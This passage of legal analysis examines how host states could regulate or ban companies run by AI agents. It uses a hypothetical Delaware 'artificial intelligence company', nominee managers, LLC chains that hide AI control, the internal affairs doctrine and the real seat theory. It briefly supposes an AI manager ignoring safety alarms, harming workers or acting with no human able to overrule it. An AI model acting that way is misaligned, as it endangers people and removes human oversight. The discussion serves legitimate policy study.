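If a law forbids AI to "control" a company without defining the term, it is unclear who controls Larkspur AIC. The agent chooses the warehouse, sets the prices and decides what to stock, but Larkspur Holdings can replace the agent or dissolve the company at any time. The AI has control if that means making the decisions. If control means having the final power over whoever makes them, Larkspur Holdings has it, and a ban on AI control would not cover the AIC.

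A legislature would probably not want to ban every automated decision, because software already sets airline fares and approves loans at companies that nobody would call AI-run. The law would need to focus on a few major decisions, such as buying land, borrowing large sums, appointing senior managers and closing the business. It might then require that a person have the authority, information and time to reject each of these decisions before it takes effect. Larkspur AIC would meet this requirement if its owners reviewed the warehouse purchase beforehand, but not if they learned of it only after the sale was complete.

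The states with personhood bans also face a drafting problem. Many laws about company control refer to a "person" with the power to direct a company, and in Tennessee "person" no longer includes software. If Tennessee prohibited any person other than a human being from controlling a company, an AI system could arguably control one without breaking the law, because it is not legally a person. The legislature could avoid this by naming AI systems expressly or by requiring that a human being be in control.

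### Existing tests of company control

Courts and legislatures have looked past a company's separate legal identity before, usually because of who owned or directed it. During the First World War, British law prohibited trade with the enemy. Continental Tyre, which was formed in England, sued Daimler for the price of goods. A German company owned almost all of Continental Tyre's shares, and its directors lived in Germany. In *Daimler v Continental Tyre* (1916), the House of Lords dismissed the claim because the company secretary who started the lawsuit had no authority to do so.

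Lord Parker, supported by several other judges, also said that an English company could have enemy character if the people who actually controlled it lived in an enemy country, took instructions from enemies or acted under their control. The shareholders' nationality could be evidence of who was giving the instructions, but it did not decide whether the company had enemy character.

This test would suit a ban on AI control because it depends on actual control, so a company could not avoid it by giving an impressive title to a manager who merely follows instructions. The test also does not affect the company's legal existence. Continental Tyre remained an English legal person throughout, and a host state could likewise accept that Larkspur AIC exists and still restrict what it may buy.

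But the facts in *Daimler* were unusually easy to establish, because the share register and the directors' addresses showed the German connection. Such records would not show that a nominee relied on software. The test also traces instructions back to the people who give them, and the instructions an AI system gives may reflect the wishes of whoever configured it. If Larkspur Holdings told the agent to buy the cheapest suitable warehouse in the region, a court might reasonably conclude that the instructions came from Larkspur Holdings.

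Florida's SB 264, a 2023 law on foreign ownership of land, uses more precise thresholds. It restricts purchases by governments, companies and people connected with seven countries, and treats buyers from China most strictly. It exempts some small indirect holdings of farmland, including a stake of less than 5% in a publicly traded company that owns the land. In its separate rules on government contracts, the act defines a controlling interest as the power to direct a company's management or policies through shares, "by contract, or otherwise". It presumes that anyone who can vote 25% of the company's voting interests, or is entitled to 25% of its profits, has a controlling interest.

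An AI system owns no shares, so a percentage threshold would never identify it. The broader phrase "by contract, or otherwise" is more useful because, in Bayern's LLC, the operating agreement is the contract that makes the company follow an algorithm. A host state could use the same phrase in its own ban if it extended the definition to software as well as persons and entities.

Florida's enforcement may be a better model than its percentages. A buyer must swear in an affidavit, under penalty of perjury, that the law does not prohibit the purchase, and the state can seek forfeiture of land bought in violation. The affidavit gives the state a named person to question if it later suspects the statement is false. A missing affidavit does not by itself undo the sale, which protects later buyers.

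Much can depend on a status test even when the buyer is human, as the litigation over SB 264 shows. Chinese citizens living in Florida challenged the law in 2023. In November 2025, a divided federal appeals panel declined to block it while the case continued. The panel found that the plaintiffs had no standing to challenge the ban on purchases, because the ban applied to people domiciled in China and the plaintiffs intended to stay in Florida. After more than two years, a central question was still whom the law covered. A test of whether a manager really makes decisions would probably produce more disputes of this kind, because a manager's independence is harder to document than a person's home.

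### Beneficial ownership reports

The United States briefly planned to collect information on the people behind most small companies. The Corporate Transparency Act, which Congress enacted in January 2021, required these companies to report their beneficial owners to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. A beneficial owner is an individual who has substantial control over a company or owns at least 25% of it. Under the rules, substantial control includes directing the company's important decisions.

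In March 2025, FinCEN issued an interim rule exempting every company formed in the United States, which removed nearly all of the more than 32 million companies FinCEN had expected to report. The reporting duty now applies only to companies formed abroad that have registered to do business in an American state, and they need not report owners who are US persons.

Larkspur AIC would therefore report nothing. The ownerless foreign company would have to report if it registered in the host state, but it would have to list individuals on the form, and an AI system is not an individual. FinCEN assumed in its guidance that every reporting company would have at least one individual with substantial control. An ownerless company might name a local officer or say it had nobody to name. A single purchase of land does not always require registration, so the company might never have to file.

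The definition has another gap. The act excludes a nominee who acts for another *individual*, because the government wants the name of the person behind the nominee, but it does not exclude someone who acts for an AI system. The company could accurately report that nominee as a person with substantial control, although the nominee made none of the decisions.

### A hired manager and a chain of companies

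Suppose Larkspur's owners give up on the AIC because of the host state's ban. They form Brackley Storage LLC, an ordinary Delaware company, and pay a retired accountant $2,000 a month to be its manager. The same AI agent picks the warehouse and drafts the contracts, which the accountant signs.

Brackley would pass most of the tests. Its owners are human, so an ownership threshold would reveal nothing unusual. Its manager is human, so Ohio's ban on AI managers would not apply. If the law still required a Delaware company to file a beneficial ownership report, Brackley's would accurately name its owners and the accountant. If a state required a Florida-style affidavit about whether an AI system owned or managed the company, the accountant could truthfully swear that none did.

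Only a test like the one in *Daimler* would cover Brackley, and the state would need evidence of how the accountant worked. If the agent made 400 proposals in a year and the accountant approved all of them, most within a minute, that would be strong evidence that the accountant was a nominee. But a careful manager with an excellent adviser might also agree almost every time, so the state would learn more by finding out whether the accountant had read the proposals, had the expertise to question them, and could have refused without losing the job. That would probably take testimony as well as computer records.

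The owners could hide the arrangement further by putting companies between the AI and the business. Brackley could appoint a Wyoming LLC as its manager, because an LLC's manager can usually be another company. The Wyoming LLC's only member could be a third LLC, whose operating agreement requires it to follow the AI's decisions. The AI would hold no office in any of the three companies. LLCs do not normally file their operating agreements with the state, so an official searching public records would find three ordinary companies and no mention of AI.

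Tracing ownership also has limits. If a person owns 40% of a parent company that owns half of Brackley, the person's indirect share of Brackley is 20%, which is under a 25% threshold even if the person dominates the parent in practice. Bayern's paired LLCs pose a harder problem. Each is the other's only member, so an investigator who follows the ownership never reaches a human being.

A law could deal with the circle by making the company prove that a human controls it. A company that could not identify anyone would fail the test, and the state would not have to find the algorithm. This works well against ownerless companies that have not tried to disguise themselves, but much less well against Brackley, which can name a willing accountant as its controller.

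### Whether governments can find out

LoPucki's claim that governments cannot tell who controls companies looks stronger since 2025, when FinCEN dropped beneficial ownership reporting for domestic companies before most of them had to comply for long. The reports would have gone into a national register, making it easier to trace the people behind shell companies. A state can still demand its own reports, but its filing office can do little to check them.

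The claim is less convincing when a state already has reason to suspect a particular company and has decided to sue it. A court can order the company to produce its operating agreement, emails, software contracts and bank records, and can have the manager questioned under oath. AI control may even be easier to prove than human control, because an AI agent normally sends its instructions through systems that keep logs, while a person can instruct a nominee in person and leave no record. The company might delete the logs, though, and a state court would have more trouble getting records from a foreign country than from Delaware. State law enforcement agencies also need a court's authorization to obtain FinCEN's ownership reports.

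In *The Rights Monster*, published on December 2, 2026, Hoel and Aguirre proposed measures intended to create better evidence in advance. They called for natural persons (human beings) to control AI systems. They also recommended registering AI systems and making their decisions readable by humans in court, so that nobody could use an AI to avoid liability. Hoel is a neuroscientist, and Aguirre is president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI. Much of their paper argues that current AI systems probably lack the kind of consciousness that would justify human-like rights, but their concern about companies does not depend on that argument.

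They fear that AI systems would acquire rights indirectly by running companies. Hoel (2026) argued in *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"* that an AI in charge of a company "inherits" the company's rights, including the ability to spend money on elections. This overstates the law, since a human chief executive does not inherit the company's rights either. The practical concern is more serious, because an unsupervised AI running a company could decide which candidates the company supported, and the company's political spending would be lawful on the same terms as anyone else's.

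Hoel and Aguirre recommend control over AI systems, which differs slightly from control over companies. Larkspur AIC might satisfy their requirement, because two people own Larkspur Holdings and can have it change or replace the agent. Hoel also accepts that human organizations can include AI. The ownerless company would have much more trouble meeting the requirement, because its founder deliberately left nobody with the power to overrule the algorithm.

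Registration would help with proof only if the people deploying an AI system complied. Brackley's owners could register the agent as an adviser, and the register would support their story. Readable decisions would be more useful in court, because a judge could compare the agent's reasons for buying the warehouse with anything the accountant had written. But an AI system's written explanation may not accurately describe how it reached a decision, and would not show whether the accountant had considered that decision.

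A host state could combine these ideas by requiring any company that buys land to name a human being who has reviewed the purchase and could have stopped it. A false statement would be perjury, and the named person could be personally liable for failing to supervise the AI. Larkspur AIC could comply by having one of its owners read the contract before the sale. The accountant could still sign for Brackley, but would probably charge more than $2,000 a month.

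## The incorporation theory and the internal affairs doctrine

American and English courts normally start with the incorporation theory, which lets the law of a company's home state decide whether a company formed elsewhere exists. American courts also apply the internal affairs doctrine, under which the same law governs relations among the company, its owners and its managers. Both rules help Larkspur AIC, since Delaware would have approved the company, its AI manager and its liability shield. But courts first adopted these rules out of courtesy and convenience, and a host state has some freedom to depart from them.

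### Comity and the Bank of Augusta

The leading American case concerned a bill of exchange, a written order to pay a fixed sum on a fixed date. An agent of the Bank of Augusta, a Georgia corporation, bought a $6,000 bill in Mobile, Alabama, in the 1830s. When nobody paid it, the bank sued Joseph Earle, an Alabama citizen who had endorsed it. Earle argued that a Georgia bank could not lawfully buy bills in Alabama. Justice John McKinley, who heard this case and two similar ones while riding circuit, ruled against all three banks. According to the Federal Judicial Center's *Circuit Court Opinions*, supporters of states' rights hailed the ruling for recognizing Alabama's power to exclude foreign banks by implication.

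The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that result in *Bank of Augusta v. Earle* (1839). Chief Justice Taney agreed that a corporation exists only through the law that created it and "cannot migrate to another sovereignty". But another state could recognize its existence and let it make contracts there, as a matter of comity. Taney described comity as voluntary and said a state may withhold it when it is contrary to the state's policy or harmful to its interests. Alabama's constitution restricted banking, but the Court found nothing in it against buying bills of exchange. Because Alabama's own courts already let foreign corporations sue, the Court presumed that the state also let them make contracts.

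Taney's opinion would support Larkspur AIC on one point. A corporation can act only through the officers or agents that its charter authorizes, so the home state's law determines who they are. If Delaware authorizes an AI agent to manage Larkspur, a court following *Bank of Augusta* would begin by accepting that the agent can act for the company.

The opinion also allowed host states to refuse comity if they made a contrary policy clear. Alabama lost because it had not done so, and an express statute against foreign banks buying bills would probably have changed the result. Today's laws against AI personhood are clear about AI but barely address companies that use it, so under *Bank of Augusta* they are weak grounds for refusing comity to an AIC. Later constitutional decisions have also narrowed a state's freedom to refuse.

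### The Restatement's rules

The American Law Institute, an organization of judges, lawyers and scholars, published the *Restatement (Second) of Conflict of Laws* in 1971. The Restatement does not bind courts, but they often follow it. Section 297 provides that incorporation by one state "will be recognized by other states". The section does not require the company to have an office, an owner or customers in the state where it is incorporated.

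Section 302 covers matters peculiar to companies, such as how they choose their directors. The home state's law applies except in the "unusual case" where another state has a more significant relationship to the particular issue. A host state could argue that Larkspur AIC is such a case, because its warehouse, its employees and most of its customers are there. The usual answer is that a company cannot sensibly have one manager in Delaware and another in Ohio, so one state's law has to determine who the manager is for all purposes.

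Under section 307, the home state's law determines whether shareholders must pay the company's debts, with no exception for unusual cases. The Restatement's wording therefore makes Larkspur Holdings' liability shield more secure abroad than Larkspur AIC's choice of manager. But a court might doubt that the drafters meant to protect an unfamiliar entity so firmly, since they were writing about corporations six years before Wyoming enacted the first American LLC statute.

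### The English rule

English courts also apply the incorporation theory. In *Arab Monetary Fund v Hashim (No 3)* (1991), an organization that Arab states had set up by treaty sued its former director general for allegedly embezzling its money. Britain had not joined the treaty, and in English law a treaty alone does not create a legal person. But the fund had its headquarters in Abu Dhabi, and the United Arab Emirates had given it legal personality by decree. The House of Lords allowed the fund to sue as an entity created by Emirati law, whether or not English law had an equivalent.

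In *Bumper Development v Metropolitan Police Commissioner*, which the Court of Appeal decided the same year, a ruined Hindu temple in southern India claimed a bronze statue of the god Shiva that a Canadian company had bought. Indian law treats a temple as able to hold property, so the court let it sue through a human representative, although an English church building could not sue in its own name. Because the temple had no shareholders, the case is a useful precedent for the ownerless company. But people decided to bring the temple's lawsuit, whereas software would make the ownerless company's decisions.

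The Foreign Corporations Act 1991 extended the rule to companies from territories that the United Kingdom does not recognize as states. An English court must treat such a company as if the territory were a recognized state, provided the territory's laws are applied by a settled court system there. An ownerless company chartered by a breakaway government could therefore qualify. A company chartered by an online community calling itself a country probably could not, because the community would have no territory or settled courts.

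### Internal and external affairs

Section 301 of the Restatement provides a useful test for separating a company's internal affairs from its dealings with outsiders. If an individual could do the same act, such as buying a warehouse or injuring a truck driver, the ordinary rules for individuals determine which law applies. An individual cannot issue shares or appoint a board of directors, so those acts are internal affairs.

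| Matter | Law that normally applies | At Larkspur AIC |
|---|---|---|
| Management | Home state | Delaware law lets an AI agent manage and lets the member replace it |
| Voting and fiduciary duties | Home state | The sole member makes the owner's decisions and owes duties of loyalty and care |
| Owner's liability for company debts | Home state | Delaware's conditional shield protects Larkspur Holdings |
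| Torts | Usually the state where the injury happened | Host state law covers the accident at the loading dock |
| Contracts | The law the parties chose or, if none, that of the most closely connected state | A supply contract might choose Delaware law |
| Employment | Usually the state where the employee works | Host state law protects the warehouse staff |
| Land | The state where the land is | Host state law governs the deed |

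The home state's law can apply even when the host state forbids its own companies the same arrangement. Delaware does not let a subsidiary vote shares in its parent. In *McDermott v. Lewis* (1987), the parent was a Panamanian company, and the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the arrangement under Panamanian law, which allowed the subsidiary to vote. Larkspur's lawyers would cite the case because a ban on AI managers, like the ban on subsidiary voting, is a rule about a company's internal organization. The host state could reply that subsidiary voting mainly harms investors, while an unsupervised AI might harm anyone.

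Employment claims, by contrast, fall outside the internal affairs doctrine. In *Brola v. Lundgren* (2025), the president of a Delaware company sued a fellow director who had sexually harassed two employees. New York courts had already awarded judgments totaling $1.8 million against the director and the company. Brola claimed that the harassment also breached the director's duty of loyalty to the company. Vice Chancellor Will of the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the claim, holding that the misconduct was "interpersonal, not a matter of corporate internal affairs". The victims' remedy lay in New York employment law. Similarly, if Larkspur's AI agent discriminated against a job applicant, the company would be subject to the host state's employment law even though Delaware had authorized the agent.

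Some disputes have both an internal and an external side. A board's power to remove its chief executive is normally an internal matter. But in *Lidow v. Superior Court* (2012), the former head of a Delaware company based in California claimed that the board had forced him out for reporting suspected wrongdoing. A California appeals court applied California law because the state had a strong interest in preventing such retaliation. A host state might similarly argue that appointing an AI manager stops being an internal matter once the manager can hurt local residents. That argument is too broad if it covers every manager, since human managers can hurt people too. It would be more persuasive if the state could point to a danger specific to the AI agent, such as a record of ignoring safety alarms.

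### New York's recent decisions

New York's highest court has strengthened the internal affairs doctrine. *Eccles v. Shamrock Capital Advisors* (2024) arose from the sale of FanDuel, a fantasy sports company formed in Scotland and based in New York. Its founders and other ordinary shareholders alleged that the directors had undervalued the company, which left the shareholders with nothing. The Court of Appeals held that Scots law governed their claims about the directors' duties, but allowed some of those claims to continue.

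*Eccles* also set a demanding test for exceptions. Someone who wants New York law to apply must show that the company has virtually no contact with its home state except its formation there, and that New York has a dominant interest in applying its law. Many ordinary Delaware companies that do all their business in New York might meet the first requirement. An AIC would have more contact with Delaware, because a Delaware committee must approve its project, its member must be a Delaware entity during the trial, and Delaware officials can inspect its records. This supervision restricts an AIC more than an ordinary LLC, but it would also help keep the AIC under Delaware law.

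In *Ezrasons v. Rudd*, the same court considered a legislature's power to override the doctrine. According to Cahill's *New York Court of Appeals Rejects Challenge to the Internal Affairs Doctrine* (2025), a New York investor in the British bank Barclays wanted to sue the bank's directors and officers on its behalf for oversight failures that had led to large fines. The investor relied on New York statutes in force for more than 60 years, one of which expressly listed the rules on such lawsuits among the provisions that "shall apply" to foreign corporations doing business in New York. Six judges nevertheless found no clear and specific intent to displace English law, while Chief Judge Wilson dissented.

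The decision matters for laws like the Ohio bill, which would ban AI managers in "any" corporation, partnership or other legal entity. If a New York statute that expressly mentioned foreign corporations was not clear enough, "any" might not be either. Courts in another state could accept less explicit wording, and the purpose of a ban on AI managers would be easier to identify than that of a technical rule about shareholder lawsuits. A legislature that wants to cover Delaware's AICs should still name foreign companies and state that the ban applies regardless of their home law.

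### Resistance from California and scholars

Section 2115 of California's Corporations Code applies several of the state's rules on voting and payments to shareholders to some foreign corporations, in place of their home state's law. Broadly, it covers a foreign corporation if more than half of its business is in California and Californians hold more than half of its voting shares. Companies listed on major stock exchanges are exempt. A California appeals court enforced the section against a Utah corporation in *Wilson v. Louisiana-Pacific Resources* (1982).

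The Delaware Supreme Court refused to follow California's section 2115 in *VantagePoint v. Examen* (2005). VantagePoint, an investment fund, held about 83% of the preferred shares in Examen, a Delaware corporation, and opposed a merger. Section 2115 would have given the preferred shareholders a separate vote, which VantagePoint could have used to block the deal. Under Delaware law, the preferred and common shareholders voted together, so VantagePoint would have lost the vote. Examen sued in Delaware, and VantagePoint sued in California a few days later. The California court paused its case, the Delaware court applied Delaware law, and the merger went ahead.

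A host state with a statute like section 2115 for AI managers could have the same problem. If Larkspur Holdings sued in Delaware first and asked the court to name the company's lawful manager, the court would almost certainly name the AI agent. But Delaware has less control over a dispute about a warehouse than over one about a merger, because a merger involving a Delaware corporation takes effect through a filing in Delaware. With a warehouse, the host state keeps the land records, employs the inspectors and can send an officer to the building.

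Some scholars would weaken the doctrine generally. Lipton (2023), in *Inside Out (or, One State to Rule Them All)*, criticized its expansion and its departure from ordinary choice-of-law rules, which usually give weight to where people and events are located. The more matters courts call internal, the more a popular state of incorporation such as Delaware can override the policies of states where companies operate. AI management strengthens this objection because whether an algorithm may run a warehouse matters to the neighbors as well as to investors, and the neighbors had no say in where the company incorporated.

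In *Internal Affairs Revisited*, Sterk (2026) argues that the internal affairs doctrine should be a standard rather than a rule. Courts would generally defer to the state of incorporation but consider the shareholder protection policies of other states with a material interest in the company. They would be more willing to apply another state's law if the company had moved its charter, incorporated abroad or did all its business in a single other state. Sterk maintains that precedent allows this, because when courts have described the doctrine as absolute, it has usually been in cases where applying it would not have frustrated the policies of a more closely connected state.

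If Larkspur AIC did all its business in the host state, it would fall within Sterk's last category. But Sterk's proposal is about protecting shareholders, and Larkspur's two human owners want an AI manager. A court would have to extend the reasoning to protect employees, creditors or the public. That extension is plausible, but it would turn a modest reform of company law into a general power to reject the home state's choice of manager.

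### Whether an AIC is a foreign LLC

LLC statutes have made much of this case law less important for registration. The uniform act on LLCs, like Idaho's statute, bars a state from refusing registration merely because the company's home state has different laws. If that rule covered Larkspur AIC, a filing officer could not reject its application merely because local companies may not have AI managers.

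The rule protects only a "foreign limited liability company", and versions of the uniform act define this differently. The 2006 version covers an unincorporated entity that its home law calls a limited liability company. Delaware's draft calls the new entity an "artificial intelligence company" (AIC), so it would probably fail that test. The 2013 version covers an unincorporated entity that "would be a limited liability company" if its founders had formed it under the host state's law. An AIC has a better chance under this version because the test depends on the entity's nature and not only its name.

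An AIC resembles an LLC in most ways. It is legally separate from its owner, it has an operating agreement, and its owner is not automatically liable for its debts. Zeberkiewicz, the draft's principal author, told Spotlight Delaware that the liability shield works "like any limited liability company". The main evidence that an AIC is not an LLC is that the Delaware General Assembly draft puts the AIC in its own chapter and treats an LLC as a different entity, one that may own an AIC. The existing *Delaware LLC Act* does not settle the question, because it defines an LLC circularly, as an LLC formed under Delaware law with one or more members.

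The definition makes more sense as a comparison of basic entity types, under which an AIC is an LLC with an unusual manager. An official might object that an AIC could never be an LLC under local law because local law does not allow an AI manager. But if a foreign company had to obey every local rule to meet the definition, almost any difference in its home law would exclude it, leaving little for the rule about differences to protect.

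The same distinction helps interpret the Idaho provision that registration does not let a foreign entity exercise powers that the closest Idaho entity lacks. A company's powers are normally things it can do in the world, such as buying land, borrowing money or suing. Who decides whether to do these things is part of its management, which the statute leaves to the home state. A court could read "power" more broadly, but one subsection would then override another.

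Larkspur AIC might also have to register under a different name. Under the 2013 uniform act, a foreign LLC's registered name must include "limited liability company" or an abbreviation, so the company could become "Larkspur AIC LLC" on the local register. If the filing office decided that an AIC was not an LLC, the company could look for a broader registration statute, such as Idaho's rule for foreign entities. Failure to find one would not alone mean that Larkspur AIC did not exist, because a company can exist under its home state's law even if it fits none of another state's registration categories.

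### How states treated earlier new entities

American courts faced a similar classification problem with business trusts, in which trustees hold the property and run the business for investors who own transferable shares. By the early twentieth century, Massachusetts courts treated such a trust as an entity and protected its shareholders from personal liability. Other states had to decide how to treat a Massachusetts trust that did business there.

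*Hemphill v. Orloff* (1928) concerned a Massachusetts trust that lent money in Michigan. An officer of the trust sued a Mrs. Orloff on a promissory note she had signed in Detroit. The trust had not registered in Michigan, where a statute prevented unregistered foreign corporations from making valid contracts. The statute defined "corporation" to include any association with corporate powers that individuals and partnerships lacked. Justice McReynolds, writing for the Supreme Court, upheld Michigan's refusal to enforce the note. He relied on the "real nature of the organization" rather than its founders' description of it as a trust.

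*Hemphill* is useful but risky for Larkspur AIC. A court that looks past the label might see an ordinary LLC and apply the ordinary registration rules. But a host state could also argue that an AIC is really software in control of property, and that the law should treat it accordingly. *Hemphill* gives that argument only limited support, because the Court compared legal attributes such as separate existence and limited liability. It did not consider how intelligent the trustees were or how they made decisions.

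A Texas appeals court went further against a foreign entity in *Means v. Limpia Royalties* (1938). Texas treated the shareholders of a business trust much like partners, who are personally liable for a partnership's debts, and the court declined to let another state's law replace that rule for a foreign business trust. The decision is the best precedent for a host state that accepts an unfamiliar entity but rejects its liability shield. Its value today is limited because the Texas legislature has adopted the rule that an entity's home law governs its owners' liability.

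LLCs went through a shorter period of doubt. After Wyoming created them in 1977, lawyers worried that states without LLC statutes would treat the owners as partners. Tax uncertainty also deterred their use until the Internal Revenue Service issued a favorable ruling in 1988. By the late 1990s every state legislature had passed an LLC statute, which largely resolved the recognition problem.

Even then, an LLC could not always get the same permissions as other owners. In *Meyer v. Oklahoma Alcoholic Beverage Laws Enforcement Commission* (1995), an Oklahoma appeals court held that an LLC could not hold a liquor store license, because the licensing law favored personal responsibility. The state recognized LLCs but kept them out of this business. A host state worried about AI could likewise start by restricting AI-controlled companies that run warehouses for dangerous chemicals, but not those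 that deal in used restaurant equipment.

Norm Ai (2026) places the AIC among entities that people contested at first and later widely adopted. One of its examples is the series LLC, which divides a single company into compartments with separate assets and debts. This example offers limited reassurance, because 17 years after Delaware authorized series LLCs in 1996, courts still had not settled whether an injured outsider had to accept the compartments. In *Alphonse v. Arch Bay Holdings* (2013), a Louisiana homeowner sued a Delaware series LLC over a foreclosure, and a trial court used Delaware law to dismiss the claim against the main company. A federal appeals court revived the claim, distinguishing a dispute with an outsider from the company's internal affairs.

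LLCs gained acceptance partly because every state wanted its own businesses to be able to use them. If no other state enacts an AIC law, and several strengthen their bans, courts will have no comparable sign that legislatures accept the form. Courts might then treat Larkspur AIC more like a Massachusetts trust in Texas than a Wyoming LLC in the 1990s.

### The Delaware draft and the injured driver

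Section 81-104 of the Delaware draft sets out which matters Delaware law would govern:

- the AIC's internal affairs;
- the member's liability for the AIC's debts;
- any contract to which the AIC is a party, unless the contract provides otherwise;
- the AIC's liability in tort, unless choice-of-law principles require another law.

The rules on internal affairs and the member's liability match what most states already do, but the contract rule goes further. If Larkspur AIC's contract for the warehouse had no choice-of-law clause, the draft would apply Delaware law to a sale of land outside Delaware. A court in the host state would use its own choice-of-law rules, which would almost always lead it to apply the law of the place where the land is. Delaware can instruct its own judges to apply section 81-104, but the section has much less force in another state's courts.

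The tort rule already yields to general principles, under which the host state's law would normally determine whether Larkspur AIC must compensate the injured truck driver. The driver could also sue in the host state. The draft's requirement to sue in the Court of Chancery does not bind the driver, because it applies to businesses that deal with the AIC after receiving its disclosures. The company might argue that the Delaware court has exclusive jurisdiction because the accident was connected with a delivery contract, but another state's court would be unlikely to turn away an injured resident on that basis.

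Larkspur Holdings' liability is harder to predict. The Innovation Attorney reports in *Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company* that scholars are already asking whether courts elsewhere would honor the liability shield against their own residents. The closest precedents favor the owner. In *Fletcher v. Atex* (1995), people who said Atex keyboards had injured them sued Atex's parent, Kodak. A federal appeals court in New York decided Kodak's liability under the law of Delaware, where Atex was incorporated, and Kodak won.

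Critics think courts should treat accident victims differently. In *Choice of Law in Veil-Piercing Litigation*, Crespi (2008) argued that courts should apply general choice-of-law principles instead of the internal affairs rule when a plaintiff asks them to pierce the corporate veil. This argument is sensible for tort cases, because a truck driver cannot negotiate before a crate falls, while a bank can investigate an AIC, charge more interest or demand that the owner guarantee the loan. In a decision summarized by JD Supra, a Delaware vice chancellor also observed that successful attempts to reach an owner usually involve torts, where the victim could not deal with the risk by contract.

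But the driver might not want to avoid Delaware law, because the draft's duty to keep the AIC adequately capitalized could make Larkspur Holdings contribute more than the driver's unpaid damages. Under section 307 of the Restatement, the home state's law governs owners' contributions, so a court in the host state could enforce this duty without rejecting the shield. The driver would probably have no equivalent right under ordinary local LLC law, so a court that replaced Delaware's rules with local ones to protect its resident could leave that resident worse off.

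The driver could also argue from the draft that the shield does not cover the accident. An AIC must tell businesses it deals with that the shield applies "solely in connection with a transaction involving the innovation", meaning the approved use of the AI agent. The chapter that creates the shield is subject to the chapter that requires this disclosure. The driver could say that a badly stacked crate has nothing to do with the approved experiment. Larkspur Holdings would answer that the quoted sentence describes a required disclosure and that the shield provision itself has no such limit. An unsympathetic judge could use ambiguities like this to hold the owner liable while claiming to apply Delaware law faithfully.

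The driver could also avoid the liability shield, because under the draft, being a member does not protect anyone from liability for their own conduct under other law. If Larkspur Holdings had switched off the agent's safety checks to save money, the driver could sue it for that decision under the host state's negligence law. Jenkins, in *Alternative Entities* (2026), questions why anyone would want an entity that protects the owners of a dangerous AI from liability. The protection is narrower than that question implies, though it could still be valuable to an owner who had behaved carefully but whose agent had not.

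### The warehouse under the home state rule

The second buyer of the warehouse would have a weak case under these rules. Delaware's records would show that Larkspur AIC existed when the seller signed the first deed, so there was a company to receive title. The second buyer might argue that the agreement was invalid because no human negotiated it for Larkspur. Delaware law would govern the agent's authority to bind the company, and the host state's law would govern whether software can take part in making a contract. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual reviewed their actions. A state that bans AI managers may therefore already accept contracts made by software.

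The company might have more trouble when it wanted to sell or mortgage the building. Land offices normally require the signer of a deed to acknowledge the signature before a notary, and only an individual can do that. Delaware's recognition of the AI agent would not change that requirement. Larkspur AIC would have to authorize a person to sign, probably someone at Larkspur Holdings. This is a small inconvenience, but it would put a person's name in the public record each time the company disposed of land.

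The attorney general's case would depend mainly on the wording of the host state's statute. The internal affairs doctrine would not protect Larkspur AIC from a clear law that prevented AI-managed companies from owning land, because land ownership is an external matter. It would offer more protection against a law that only voided the AI agent's appointment. A court following *Ezrasons* would want clear evidence that the legislature meant to regulate the managers of foreign companies. Without that evidence, it would probably leave the appointment to Delaware law.

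The same rule applies to the ownerless company. If its home country's law really allows a company without owners, a court would ordinarily accept that it exists. But the exceptions are more likely to apply to it. Its only connection with its home country may be a registered address, which would satisfy the first half of the *Eccles* test. It is also harder to argue that it "would be" an LLC in the host state, because under the uniform act an LLC normally dissolves after 90 days without a member. So even without a law against AI, a filing office that would have to register Larkspur AIC could have a defensible reason to reject the ownerless company.

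## The real seat theory and the location of an AI manager

Under the incorporation theory, a company needs nothing in its home state except a registered address. The real seat theory instead applies the law of the place from which the company's managers actually run it. American states do not use this theory, so it would affect Larkspur AIC only if the company expanded into continental Europe. Larkspur Holdings could then lose its liability shield there. But a court would first have to decide where an AI agent manages the company from, and the existing test assumes a human manager.

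### Why some countries look for the real seat

*Déjà Vu All Over Again* (Doré, 2014) dates the real seat theory to the mid-nineteenth century. One account it cites describes the theory as a response by France and Belgium to losing company formations to England, then Europe's preferred place to incorporate. The usual justification is that a company's creditors, employees, suppliers and shareholders are mostly near its headquarters, so the law of that place should protect them.

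The rules Germany had to defend included a minimum capital of €25,000 for a GmbH, strong rights for minority shareholders, and employee participation in management (Baelz and Baldwin 2002, *The End of the Real Seat Theory (Sitztheorie)*). A founder allowed to run a German business through an English company with £1 of capital would avoid all of them.

The same reasoning extends to AI. If a founder in Leipzig formed a company abroad so that software could manage a local warehouse without the human director a GmbH must have, that would be the kind of evasion the theory is meant to prevent.

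### The German test

Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof, or BGH), places a company's real seat "where the fundamental governance decisions are effectively transformed into ongoing managerial acts", in Baelz and Baldwin's translation. The formula comes from the legal scholar Sandrock. It gives little weight to where directors set broad policy and much more to where somebody carries it out day to day.

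OLG Hamburg, a German regional appeals court, applied the test in detail in its judgment *11 U 231/04* (2007). An Isle of Man company claimed €47.5 million that it said was in its account with the defendant. It had a resident director and company secretary on the island, held board meetings there at least once a year, and prepared its accounts and tax return there. These ties did not keep its seat on the island, because its only remaining activity was pursuing its claims, and two employees of its German parent did that work from Germany. The court relied on details such as letterheads and the reply address. It found that the seat had moved to Germany on February 14, 2002, the day the company replaced its directors.

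OLG München's *Brexit means Brexit* (2021) also found paperwork insufficient to prove a company's seat. A British company that described itself as an online cosmetics retailer wanted an injunction against alleged price fixing. It produced letters and an invoice from accountants, but its British business address was the accountants' address, and its website gave a post office box in Berlin. The court held that bookkeeping and tax filings are secondary tasks that do not create a seat, and that the company had failed to show it was managed from Britain.

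These cases suggest that Brackley Storage's seat would probably be in Munich if the retired accountant who signs its contracts worked there, even if the AI agent made every decision on a computer in Ireland. The accountant would be the person turning decisions into acts. A nominee who lived abroad and did nothing would, like the Isle of Man director, have little bearing on where the seat is.

### Where an AI manager does its work

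An AI-managed company may have no such person. Suppose Larkspur AIC buys a warehouse in Leipzig. Its AI agent runs in data centers in Ireland and Sweden, the agent's developer is in San Francisco, and the owners of Larkspur Holdings live in Delaware. Suppose also, for the moment, that no treaty protects American companies in Germany.

Server location is a poor test of an AI manager's location, although it is the most literal one because the computation behind each decision happens there. A cloud provider may move the work between data centers without telling its customer. If the seat moved too, the company's governing law and its owner's liability could change overnight. Founders could also choose their company law by selecting a hosting region, which would defeat the theory's purpose. And the German test depends on where decisions take effect as acts of management, so where a manager thinks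 is not decisive even when the manager is human.

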